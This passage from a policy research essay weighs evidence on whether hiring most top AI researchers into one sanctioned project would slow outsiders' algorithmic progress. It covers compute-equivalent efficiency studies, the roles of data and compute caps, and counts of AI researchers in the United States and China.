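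The threefold rate errs in the opposite direction because it leaves out post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoner. Ho and a colleague estimate that early reasoning models alone brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests.

Whether outsiders can catch up also depends on how performance is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares developers whose spending on compute stays constant with developers whose spending grows exponentially, while both benefit from the same improvements in chips and algorithms. If the measure has a ceiling, as the success rate on a fixed task does, the gap between them eventually vanishes. If it has no ceiling, the gap closes only when performance $P(C)$ grows more slowly with compute $C$ than $\log\log C$, which is extremely slow. In the paper's example,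 an engineer who wants an AI system to handle tasks of a set length reliably will eventually see little difference between the two developers' models, while an engineer who wants to hand over ever longer tasks will always prefer the bigger spender's.

Governments that want to keep one particular weapon design from outsiders are in the first engineer's position, and outsiders will eventually have it too. But the proof assumes that algorithmic progress is shared, and employing most top researchers in one sanctioned project is meant to prevent that sharing.

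### Retraining the old designs

Measuring the rate of progress doesn't show who or what produced it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reconstruct the efficiency gains of 2012 to 2023 piece by piece. Ho's 2024 paper had estimated those gains at 22,000-fold in total.

Gundlach and colleagues measure efficiency improvements as compute-equivalent gains. If a new method needs compute $C/f(C)$ to match the old method's performance at compute $C$, the gain is $f(C)$. Earlier work mostly treated $f$ as a single number, but they let it vary with the size of the training run.

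They began with ablations, experiments that change one component of a model and measure how much more compute it then needs to reach the same error. They tested activation functions, ways of encoding word order, normalisation, learning-rate schedules and optimisers on a small transformer. Most of these improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. With all the changes combined, including the transformer design itself, the modern model was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so studies that combine individually measured gains this way exaggerate the total. Including generous estimates from other papers for better data, better tokenisers (which cut text into units) and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each word) raised the figure to about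 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

The next experiments trained each design at a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the error that training can remove:

$$L - L_{\text{irreducible}} = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

A larger $\alpha$ means that extra compute helps more. The modern transformer had an $\alpha$ of 0.093. An early-style transformer, without four of the later refinements, had 0.089, so those refinements add a nearly constant factor at any size. The LSTM had 0.067. Setting the transformer's error equal to the LSTM's gives an efficiency advantage that grows as

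$$C^{\,0.093/0.067 - 1} \approx C^{\,0.39},$$

or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the transformer's training compute.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for a leading training run in 2023.

| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 scale | Share of logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 16% |
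| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Chinchilla rebalancing corrects how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020, an OpenAI team led by Jared Kaplan had recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a bigger model. In 2022, a DeepMind team used a model named Chinchilla to show that model size and the amount of training text should grow together. This correction and the transformer account for 88% of the gains reconstructed in the study, which is the figure people usually quote from it. The study calculates these shares using logarithms because the factors multiply.

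The total is uncertain. The final experiments took three days on eight older graphics processors, and the extrapolation covers more than four orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction could put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves pinned to measured results at $10^{16}$ FLOP. The figure has also changed between versions. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning gives 6,930. Epoch AI's essay discusses a still earlier version, whose curves implied more than 20,000 at $10^{23}$ FLOP.

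The share due to the two big changes has stayed near 90% and holds up in most of the sensitivity tests. It could still change with a stronger LSTM baseline. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the difference in scaling exponents and reduce the share credited to the transformer.

### Thirty authors, or a great many chips

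On one reading, these results strongly support the idea that employing most top researchers in one project would slow progress elsewhere. Eight people wrote the transformer paper and 22 wrote the Chinchilla paper. If those thirty people account for 88% of a decade's progress, then research contributions are far more unequal than any modeller has assumed, and a project could quickly hire the next thirty.

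Credit for an efficiency gain does not show how much of it the credited researchers caused. Chinchilla corrected a mistake made by equally distinguished researchers. Kaplan's co-authors included Alec Radford and Dario Amodei. The 3.7-fold gain attributed to Chinchilla also assumes that developers had followed Kaplan's advice, but nobody knows whether they did for many of the models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 and several hundredfold at the scale of 2023. That advantage grew because other people bought more chips, and it required no further invention by the eight researchers who introduced the transformer.

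On the other reading, the gains come from compute. Byrnes (2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose everyone switched to transformers in 2018 and then spent seven years training bigger models without changing their algorithms. A study that compared each year's models with an LSTM would still find steady algorithmic progress, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues give a numerical example in which a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

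The compute that a transformer needs to reach a given capability doesn't fall because somebody else trains a larger transformer. The part of measured progress that came from training larger models was therefore never catch-up progress, and outsiders whose chips stay fixed can't expect it to continue for them. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, the gains between 2012 and 2023 may have been only about twentyfold in total, or 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, closing a hundredfold gap would take 17 years. This is too pessimistic for outsiders with $10^{25}$ FLOP, since refinements that never show up in tiny models may work for them. But the dependence on scale suggests that restricting chips by itself slows algorithmic progress.

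If a future invention scaled as the transformer did, outsiders with a hundredth of the project's compute would get about a sixth of the project's efficiency gain from it, even if they read about it right away.

The two readings are compatible. Without the transformer, more chips would have been used to train LSTMs, with much smaller gains. But the compute reading lowers the value of hiring, because it implies that outsiders under a tight restriction on chips would be slow even if they kept their best people. Hiring might still stop them from making the next invention comparable to the transformer.

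### Better data

Ho doubts that scale explains everything, since capabilities improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. He gives more weight to data, as does Beren Millidge in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Millidge objects to calling whatever compute doesn't explain "algorithmic progress". Early language models trained on raw web pages, while later ones train on filtered, rewritten and partly machine-generated text aimed at the tasks customers care about. Surge AI, which sells training data, had more than a billion dollars in revenue, and Epoch AI's essay puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on data in the billions.

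In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) experimentally compared the gains from changes in model recipes with the gains from changes in public datasets. The recipes went from GPT-2's to that of the open model OLMo-2, and the datasets went from the Reddit-linked pages of 2019 to a 2025 corpus filtered by trained classifiers. The data accounted for more of the improvement, though they call it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less. Other evidence suggests that data has a smaller effect. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison of web datasets in which most of the older ones were within a factor of three of each other.

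Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small public project, shows how these sources of efficiency might combine. It matches GPT-2, a model from 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. Byrnes guesses that the 600-fold saving comes from 6-fold cheaper hardware, 5-fold better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold better use of the chips and 8-fold better data. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold over seven years, or a little under twofold a year, and better data is the largest factor. Byrnes calls the breakdown a sanity check. Nobody was racing to reproduce GPT-2, so outsiders with a stronger motive might progress faster.

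If better data produced most of the gains, it is harder to credit them to elite researchers. Collecting, filtering and writing good training material takes money, contractors and many people making modest improvements. A few researchers may still have had the ideas that made the filtering work, but no study has counted them. A sealed project could keep its datasets secret more easily than its ideas, but outsiders can keep improving public datasets without its help.

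### Whose inventions they were

*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) is the best attempt to list the inventors, but it is already dated. Cottier and his colleagues used a survey of large language models to identify 26 innovations that came at least partly from industry and were used in at least one of the ten largest well-documented models. They traced each innovation to the earliest paper they could find. Google, not counting DeepMind, had originated 14, OpenAI five and Meta three. The results are similar when the innovations are weighted by how often the ten models used them, with 55 adoptions for Google's innovations, 19 for OpenAI's and 13 for Meta's.

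The innovations were also concentrated among individuals. According to the list's references, Noam Shazeer co-wrote the sources for nine of the 26 innovations. Some of the nine come from the same paper, but he is still an author on six of the 23 papers. This is some of the most direct published evidence for the idea that a small group of top researchers is irreplaceable.

However, the sample is biased towards that idea, because Cottier and colleagues were comparing companies and left out innovations from universities alone, including Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers. They also warn that their choice of innovations and origins is somewhat arbitrary. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses different rules and shows less concentration. It lists 36 pre-training innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used or cited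 as inspiration. Seven came from universities and six from China, and Shazeer is an author of two. The list includes many engineering methods for spreading a training run across chips, and it counts innovations equally, whether they saved 5% or 90%. Five of the six Chinese entries are DeepSeek's own, and Barnett thinks this overstates China's share because developers tend to cite themselves.

Nobody can properly update either list. Cottier and colleagues left out GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 because OpenAI and Google had said too little about how they built them, and Barnett's list covers only open models. A new count would mostly record which companies still publish. It could show a shift towards Chinese and academic inventors even if the most valuable work was happening, unpublished, in three or four American companies. The project's recruiters would also struggle with this secrecy, because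 they would be choosing people for discoveries that their employers don't disclose.

### What one firm knows and what everybody knows

Secrecy leaves a trace in performance, which makes another kind of study possible. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected the training compute and test scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model $i$ they estimated

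$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $y_i$ is the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and $c_i$ is training compute. The term $\delta_t$ captures improvements that all developers made by period $t$, $\nu_j$ captures whatever sets developer $j$ apart, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remainder for each model.

Shared progress came to a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, a little over threefold a year. All of it appears between the first and second of the study's three periods, so the annual rate is a poor guide to future progress. Differences between developers were larger, with the most efficient needing about one sixty-first of the compute that small developers did. Efficiency also varied within a single company, by a factor of 41 between its models at the 90th and 10th percentiles.

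Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of frontier performance to compute. The compute used for the best model grew about 5,000-fold over the period. Shared and firm-specific improvements mattered much more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on the test fell fiftyfold, and the two kinds of improvement contributed about equally. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold.

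The project would work at the frontier, where progress depends mostly on chips. Outsiders would be reproducing older results with less compute, which depends more on methods. Hiring away skilled people should therefore hurt outsiders more than it helps the project.

It is less clear that the firm-specific part consists of elite talent. The largest advantages belong to Microsoft and Nvidia, neither of which had the strongest models of the period. OpenAI's estimated advantage is about tenfold, with a standard error almost as large. Microsoft's small Phi models are a well-known example of training on synthetic data, and Mertens and colleagues mention good datasets and teacher models, which stay with a company when its researchers leave, among the possible ingredients of secret sauce.

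The study is also limited because it excludes reasoning models and relies on outside estimates of training compute for 16 models, including important proprietary ones. Dropping those 16 doesn't change the main pattern.

### Inventing with few chips

If compute produced most of the gains, restricting chips might slow outsiders enough without hiring researchers. Barnett, who works at MIRI, tested a version of this idea by estimating the compute used to develop each of the 36 innovations in his study, then calculating how many of the original experiments would have stayed within various caps.

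A group with eight H100 chips could have developed about half of the innovations. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep twice that many chips unmonitored. A group limited to the total number of operations used to train GPT-2 could also have developed about half. Nine of the innovations needed almost no computation in total, mostly because they rearrange a calculation without changing the result. Testing some of these nine at scale still took many chips for a short time, more than a thousand in two cases. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

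The count understates the difficulty in some ways, because it includes only successful experiments and only the first paper on each idea. It therefore misses failures and the later work of checking that a method still helps in a large model. The computation required is also growing about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that need a substantial amount, and by 2028 the typical one would take $10^{24}$ FLOP and about a thousand H100s. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would use computation more sparingly, stop bad experiments sooner and look for ideas that suit small machines.

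Counting innovations equally also hides which of them fall under the cap. The transformer falls well under it, since its inventors used about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips of the time. The Chinchilla experiments took about $10^{23}$ FLOP, and the cap would have forbidden them. Gundlach and colleagues worry that researchers with little compute will overlook scale-dependent innovations because these look unimpressive in small experiments. That fits Chinchilla well but not the transformer, which was already several times as efficient as an LSTM in their smallest experiments. The most valuable invention in the record therefore took little compute to make or to recognise, even though exploiting it took enormous computers.

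This is the best argument that hiring top researchers would slow progress elsewhere more than a restriction on chips alone. Outsiders with a few machines could still discover an advance as important as the transformer, and whether they did would depend on which researchers were among them. They would benefit much less from it than the project would, unless they shared it with someone who had more chips.

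### If somebody else would have found it

Hiring an inventor delays an invention only until someone else has the idea. If several teams are usually close behind, one researcher's many achievements are weak evidence of what would have happened without that researcher.

No study measures this for AI. The nearest evidence is the trouble Cottier and colleagues had deciding who came first. Pre-normalisation, a change to the order of operations inside a transformer that makes training more stable, could be credited to at least four papers, and two versions of the idea share the name. They dropped weight decay from the list because it traces back to a 1943 Soviet mathematics paper. The dates in Barnett's catalogue also hint that more than one group notices when models outgrow the hardware. In September 2019 a team at Nvidia published a way of splitting a model that was too big for one chip, and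 less than three weeks later a Microsoft team published a quite different method.

Byrnes suggests that something similar explains the timing of Chinchilla. Kaplan's error mattered little until training runs became huge, and finding it took a series of expensive runs. Once it did matter, somebody corrected it fairly soon. Byrnes associates this view with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who wrote in 2018 that twenty good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, software and data of 2017, could plausibly come close to the state of the art in about three years.

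A comment on Byrnes's post offers a counterexample. The commenter plotted published results on a test of common sense and found that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two openly documented families of models from 2023 while using about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes replied that Gopher had probably benefited from better data, since DeepMind had about twenty times as much text from books. The comparison is informal. Whether or not Byrnes is right about the data, capable people working in public had still not matched a leading laboratory's advantage two years later.

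Hiring away top researchers could slow outside progress less when several teams are close to the same discovery. Suppose the project hires 80% of the teams that might make a given discovery, chosen at random. If only one team is close, there is an 80% chance that the project has it. If three are close, the chance that it has all three is 51%, so outsiders make the discovery without much delay about half the time. But the teams wouldn't be chosen at random. Nvidia's and Microsoft's engineers both worked at large American companies with plenty of chips, as did most of the people on Cottier and colleagues' list. A project that absorbed those companies' research staff would often get both the team that would have made a discovery first and the team that would have made it next. Near-simultaneous discovery is therefore a strong reason to doubt that hiring a few stars would slow progress elsewhere,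 but a weaker reason to doubt that hiring most of the field would.

Almost all of these examples are refinements. No rival team is known to have been about to publish the transformer. This may mean that the transformer was a rarer kind of achievement, or only that rivals who were close had no reason to say so afterward.

### A new paradigm from somewhere else

All this evidence concerns language models, which Byrnes thinks a different kind of AI will replace. This AI wouldn't depend on training data for its abilities and would need very little compute to get from a random starting point to AGI. He describes it in an earlier essay subtitled "Brain in a box in a basement". Researchers working on such a system could test ideas quickly and cheaply, so a small group outside the leading laboratories might produce it.

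He finds some support in the history of language models. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. If a field gets close to the best available efficiency soon after somebody finds the right approach, an obscure new approach could become very powerful without thousands of person-years of refinement.

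Several readers thought Byrnes's estimate was too low. One listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including Muon, an optimiser that may double efficiency by itself. A member of Gundlach's team replied that they had only set out to explain the years up to 2023. Other readers pointed out that training models to reason has given them abilities that older models lack, however carefully they are prompted. Byrnes raised his figure after the first round of comments. He says that he has never trained a language model and that the analogy is weak evidence about a future paradigm.

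The evidence that past gains depended on scale counts somewhat against him. The one paradigm change in the data, from LSTMs to transformers, came from Google, and its benefits grew in proportion to compute. If the next one is similar, a group that discovered it in a basement would soon need far more chips than it could fit there. But a single case can't establish a rule, and studies of how language models improved can't detect an approach that nobody has tried at scale. Scher and colleagues take the possibility of such an approach seriously enough to give it as one of their reasons for banning research outright.

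If Byrnes is right, the project would hire the wrong people. Its recruiters would rely on publications, reputations and the staff lists of the leading companies, which identify people who are good at improving language models. The researchers who mattered would be working on something else, perhaps on how the brain learns, and might not count as AI researchers at all. Hiring the language-model specialists wouldn't slow this other work, and could even help it slightly if funders and students who would have followed the best-known specialists looked for other ideas instead.

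## Counts of AI researchers in companies, universities and China

The published credits of six leading AI models name about 2,700 people, while the 2025 programme of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, names more than 25,000. About a fifth of the people in the model credits worked for Chinese companies, and about two fifths of the conference authors work in China. How much a sanctioned project could take from outsiders depends on which list better represents the people who produce algorithmic progress.

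### Staff at the leading companies

Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 credited contributors across six models. Google named 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, Meta 559 for Llama 3 and OpenAI 470 for GPT-5. The Chinese lists are shorter, with 199 people for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 for Moonshot's Kimi K2. Anthropic and xAI don't publish comparable lists, and other companies may also have enough talent, so Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ around 5,000 technical staff.

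This figure is rough because companies have different rules about whom to credit, and somebody who changed employers between models may appear twice. The lists also date from 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI's staff has been more than doubling each year. The lists probably undercount the Chinese side. TMTPost's *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (2025) reports a study that found 633 AI researchers at Alibaba, over three times as many as the Qwen3 paper credits, and 992 at Tencent, which is not among the six.

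The critical group may be much smaller. Scher and colleagues say people commonly believe it numbers in the hundreds. They cite a 2025 interview with David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who said the number of people he would trust to develop a frontier model with a giant compute budget was "sub-150". A government could plausibly make very generous offers to 150 people.

But Luan's estimate covers people he would trust with an enormous training run. Outsiders under chip restrictions couldn't do a run that large, so they would need a different group, people who can get more out of less computing power. Because Luan's group is so small, each refusal would also be a significant loss to the project. If a third of the 150 declined, fifty of the world's best researchers would still be available to outsiders, which would be enough to keep most of their research going under the earlier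 model of scarce skills.

### People a research ban would have to watch

Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the restricted skills, a range wide enough to fit either those 5,000 staff or the roughly 70,000 people who attend top AI conferences. They also give figures for larger groups. About a million people work for the most relevant hardware companies, which matters because the treaty would restrict research on better AI chips as well as on algorithms. Millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had 8 million users in April 2025, and about 4.8 million people have taken Andrew Ng's introductory machine-learning course.

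The upper end of the estimate is uncertain because attending a conference requires no particular skill and one person can attend several. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics on the field, gives about 101,000 attendances at 16 conferences in 2025, including 26,380 at NeurIPS. Organisers also struggle to count online attendees.

The project would hire only the researchers who contribute most, but inspectors enforcing a ban would have to know about everyone who could, for example, sharply reduce the compute needed to train a general-purpose system. That includes many people now working on medical diagnosis or industrial robots, which the treaty would still permit. Anyone with these skills whom the project doesn't hire could replace, elsewhere, someone it does. If 50,000 people have the skills and the project employs 5,000 of them, outsiders can draw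 on the other 45,000, though these would probably be weaker researchers.

Estimates of the total number of AI researchers vary widely. According to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post article, the research-data company Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. The AI Index uses data from another company, Zeki, which counts 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States, almost sixteen times Digital Science's figure. Zeki includes people who have produced research, data repositories or models, and it does not cover China. Comparing Digital Science's Chinese figure with Zeki's American one would therefore wrongly suggest that the United States has more AI researchers than China.

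### The authors at NeurIPS 2025

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026, is the most detailed recent count. NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors for its 2025 conference. Ma and Yang traced 10,280 of these authors, about 40%, from first degree to current job. They define a researcher's origin as the country where the researcher earned an undergraduate degree, so a Chinese citizen who earned one at Berkeley counts as American.

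| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Authors working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Authors of Chinese origin | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-origin authors who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin authors in the US for each US-origin author in China | 46 | 30 |

China has gained mostly by training more people and keeping more of them. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* reports that the number of tracked authors of Chinese origin rose from 1,460 to 5,903, though Ma and Yang also tracked more people in the later year. Of the roughly 4,100 who now work in China, 97% took their first degree there. Only about a third of the roughly 3,500 working in the United States took theirs in America. A project that recruited in the United States would therefore hire many people with families and citizenship abroad, which lends some support to MacAskill's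 point that other governments could forbid their citizens to join.

The United States still keeps a larger share of its own graduates (89%) than South Korea (77%), China or Europe (60%). The Carnegie Endowment also reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These net figures match the number of tracked authors who work in each country minus the number who took a first degree there, so they include people who moved ten or twenty years ago. China can therefore have a large net loss while employing more of the tracked authors than any other country.

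The data have weaknesses. According to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026), they come from career histories that researchers enter themselves on OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses for submissions, and Ma and Yang processed them with AI coding tools and human checks. The sample leaves out people without a full profile and contains too many academics and too few people from industry. Ma and Yang say this does not affect the direction of change for China or the United States, but the level also matters for a project that recruits from companies. An independent analysis by The Economist found that 51% of the 2025 authors began their careers in China, while Carnegie found that 57% took their first degree there. The gap might come from the different definitions, or profiles might be more complete for some groups than for others.

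### Why older figures disagree

The earlier editions, which people still quote, came from MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025. According to its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, staff randomly sampled 186 papers from NeurIPS 2022 and looked up their 867 authors on LinkedIn and personal websites. The margin of error was 7 percentage points. The 2019 edition covered 675 authors. For its new comparison, Carnegie tracked 3,153 of the 9,617 authors from 2022, so its figures for that conference can differ from MacroPolo's by several points.

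MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) treats NeurIPS authors in general as roughly the top 20% of the field. Its methodology separately covers the 955 authors whose papers NeurIPS chose for oral presentation. It calls this group the "most elite", or about the top 2%. A number quoted from MacroPolo may describe either group.

Some counts differ because they classify researchers by where they work rather than by who employs them. MacroPolo recorded both, so a Tencent researcher in California is in the United States by location and in China by headquarters. The distinction matters for some of the most important work, such as ResNet, whose central idea is now part of nearly all generative AI models. Kaiming He and his co-authors developed it at an American company's laboratory in Beijing. Kaiming He has since moved to MIT and Google DeepMind.

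A web page titled MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker* puts China's retention of its top talent at 11%, down from 16%. These figures are best ignored because the page adds authors from other conferences, unlike the method MacroPolo documented for its own tracker, and because they are far below Carnegie's 57% and 69%.

Carnegie's sample is larger than MacroPolo's but not necessarily more accurate. A random sample of 10,280 authors would have a margin of error below one percentage point. Ma and Yang's sample relied on profiles, so it can be wrong by more than that at any size, because people without profiles may live in different places. MacroPolo's smaller sample had more random error but didn't depend on who had filled in a profile.

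The next edition may be harder to interpret. In March 2026, NeurIPS announced rules that would have excluded papers from institutions under American sanctions, including several Chinese technology companies. It reversed the decision four days later and apologised. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that Chinese professional bodies had meanwhile withdrawn travel funding and called for a boycott. If Chinese researchers send their papers elsewhere, China's share of NeurIPS authors could fall even as its share of AI talent keeps growing.

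### Hiring every author in the United States

The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives Carnegie's shares as 34.2% for the United States and 40.6% for China. If these hold for all 25,677 authors, about 8,800 work in the United States. A project that hired all of them would leave out nearly 17,000 of that year's authors, about 10,400 in China and 6,500 in other countries.

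Carnegie didn't trace 60% of the authors, so this estimate could shift somewhat. If the American share among them were ten percentage points higher or lower than in the sample, about 15,400 or 18,400 authors would remain outside the project, which is most of them in either case.

If all authors contribute equally, nobody replaces those who leave, and no findings leak out, then outsiders would keep 81% of their pace, using the earlier duplication exponent of 0.5. They would close the hundredfold gap in 5.2 years instead of 4.2, so the project would gain one year by hiring almost 9,000 people. If only half of them accepted, it would gain about five months.

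Counting model contributors gives a very different result. The three American companies account for 2,164 of the 2,708 names. If only the people on this list mattered, and the project hired everyone at those three companies, outsiders would keep a fifth of their research input and need 9.4 years. The argument that hiring top researchers would greatly slow progress elsewhere therefore depends partly on the claim that conference authors are the wrong people to count.

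### Do papers measure the right skill?

There is good evidence that skill at writing papers is not the same as skill at building advanced systems. The AI Index from Stanford HAI attributes 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 to universities and 11.5% to companies. But companies produced 87 of the 95 models from 2025 on Epoch AI's list of notable models, which are selected for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or high citations. Universities produced one by themselves.

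The comparison between countries shows a similar reversal.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI publications, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% |
| Countries of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 | 46 papers | 41 papers |
| NeurIPS authors, 2025 | 34% | 41% |
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 |
| Credited contributors to six models, by company | 80% | 20% |

China publishes more than twice as many papers as the United States, but American developers release about five notable models for every three Chinese ones. Both countries' publication shares are too low because the database lists no country for 39% of papers. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the web version of the same chapter, has higher model counts, with 59 American and 35 Chinese, but the ratio is nearly the same.

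Conference authors and frontier staff also seem to have different backgrounds. According to the Washington Post summary on 凤凰网, The Economist found that 15% of GPT-5's contributors had at least one Chinese degree. KrASIA gives a figure of 38% for top researchers at American organisations in 2022. But OpenAI may be unusual, because a leaked list suggested that half of the original team at Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China.

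The label "elite" also covers more people than it used to. NeurIPS had 2.7 times as many authors in 2025 as in 2022, and the average paper now has more than four authors. If contributions are as unequal as the Pareto curves assume, it matters a great deal where the top few hundred authors live, which an average over 10,000 authors doesn't show.

Still, the gap between papers and models makes academics look weaker than they are. A university that can't afford a large training run won't appear on a list of notable models, no matter how good its researchers are. Companies have also become more secretive. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Companies produced 19 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2022 but only six of those of 2024, and this drop probably reflects secrecy more than a decline in their researchers' ability.

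Counting innovations is a better test than counting papers or finished models. Universities account for about 19% of the innovations on Barnett's list, which is far less than their share of papers but far more than their share of notable models. Including unpublished company work could lower the 19% figure.

NeurIPS authors are also relevant because the conference covers computational efficiency, model compression and knowledge transfer, which includes distillation, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Outsiders would need these skills to match an old capability with fewer chips. Someone who has spent five years getting results from eight graphics cards may be very useful to outsiders under a compute cap, but of little use to a frontier company.

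Conference authorship is therefore a poor measure of who could build the next frontier system today, but a reasonable one of who could help outsiders catch up slowly. The 9.4-year figure calculated from the company lists is probably too high, because it gives no weight to anyone at a university or at a company missing from the six lists. The 5.2-year figure is probably too low, because it gives a first-year doctoral student the same weight as the lead designer of GPT-5.

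### Recruiting across borders

An American project might struggle to attract talent from abroad, because fewer AI researchers are moving to the United States. According to the AI Index chapter from Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving there fell 89% between 2017 and 2025, with a fall of 80% in the last year alone. The twelve-month average of net arrivals fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. The data, from Zeki, exclude China, so these figures mainly describe countries such as India, Canada and Germany.

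American policy is part of the cause, and a government serious about a sanctioned project could reverse it. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) says the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers. Stan mentions a proposed fee of $103,265 for new H-1B visas, the main visas for skilled workers. Ma's Washington Post article recommends revoking a proclamation from Trump's first term that restricts the entry of Chinese graduate students.

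Chinese AI researchers who have moved to the United States tend to stay. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed up MacroPolo's sample from NeurIPS 2019. Of 100 Chinese researchers who had worked for American organisations in 2019, 87 were still in the United States in 2025, ten had returned to China and three had moved elsewhere, according to KrASIA. The project could probably hire many of these people, unless its security rules excluded anyone with relatives in China.

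The 10,400 or so authors working in China would be much harder to recruit. Ma told an interviewer that Chinese pay is now fairly close to Silicon Valley levels, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). Beijing has also introduced rules that let it bar citizens from leaving for months or years if they break export controls in a way that threatens the country's industrial or technological security. Those rules don't cover every researcher who accepts a foreign job, but the Chinese government could easily extend them if it saw the project as an attempt to strip the country of talent.

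China struggles to attract foreign researchers, despite a new visa for scientists and lucrative research grants. It would probably not outbid the project for American ones, but it doesn't need to, because almost all of its NeurIPS authors trained in China, and more of them now stay there.

### If China joined

The next table repeats the calculation for different memberships, counting every author equally. The figure for MacAskill's nine founding countries relies on a guess, because Carnegie's published shares don't cover all of them. In Zeki's data, the founders other than the United States have about half of the people outside the United States and China, so the table gives them half of the NeurIPS authors outside those two countries.

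| Where the project recruits | Authors left outside | Years to close the gap if everyone joins | If half join |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16,900 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| MacAskill's nine founders | about 13,600 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Every country except China | 10,400 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| The nine founders and China | about 3,200 | 12.0 | 5.6 |

A project that hired every author outside China would still leave a very large group of researchers in China. The country has its own universities and chips, and some of its companies already produce models close to the frontier. The project would slow China mainly by ending the flow of papers from abroad.

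If China joined, the remaining authors would be spread across countries such as France, India, Switzerland and Singapore, and few of them have worked on a frontier system. If Hong Kong is counted with mainland China, France would be the only country outside the project for which the AI Index gives a 2025 count of notable models, and it had one. The contributor lists are consistent with this, since all six models came from American or Chinese companies.

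China's membership alone wouldn't mean that the project employed Chinese researchers. Many would not want to move to the United States, and Beijing might not let its best researchers leave, so the project would probably need a site in China. Each government would then have to trust the other's security staff to protect their shared secrets. China could instead leave its researchers where they are and forbid frontier research outside the project. That would also slow outsiders, but through the kind of ban that Scher and colleagues propose rather than through hiring, and the ban would work only as well as inspectors could check compliance.

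How much Chinese membership delays outsiders depends heavily on how many people join. Adding China to the nine founders delays outsiders by a further six years if everybody joins, but by only about ten months if half do, because some 14,400 of the 25,677 authors are then still outside the project.

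## Historical evidence from scientists who were removed, secluded or paid to stay

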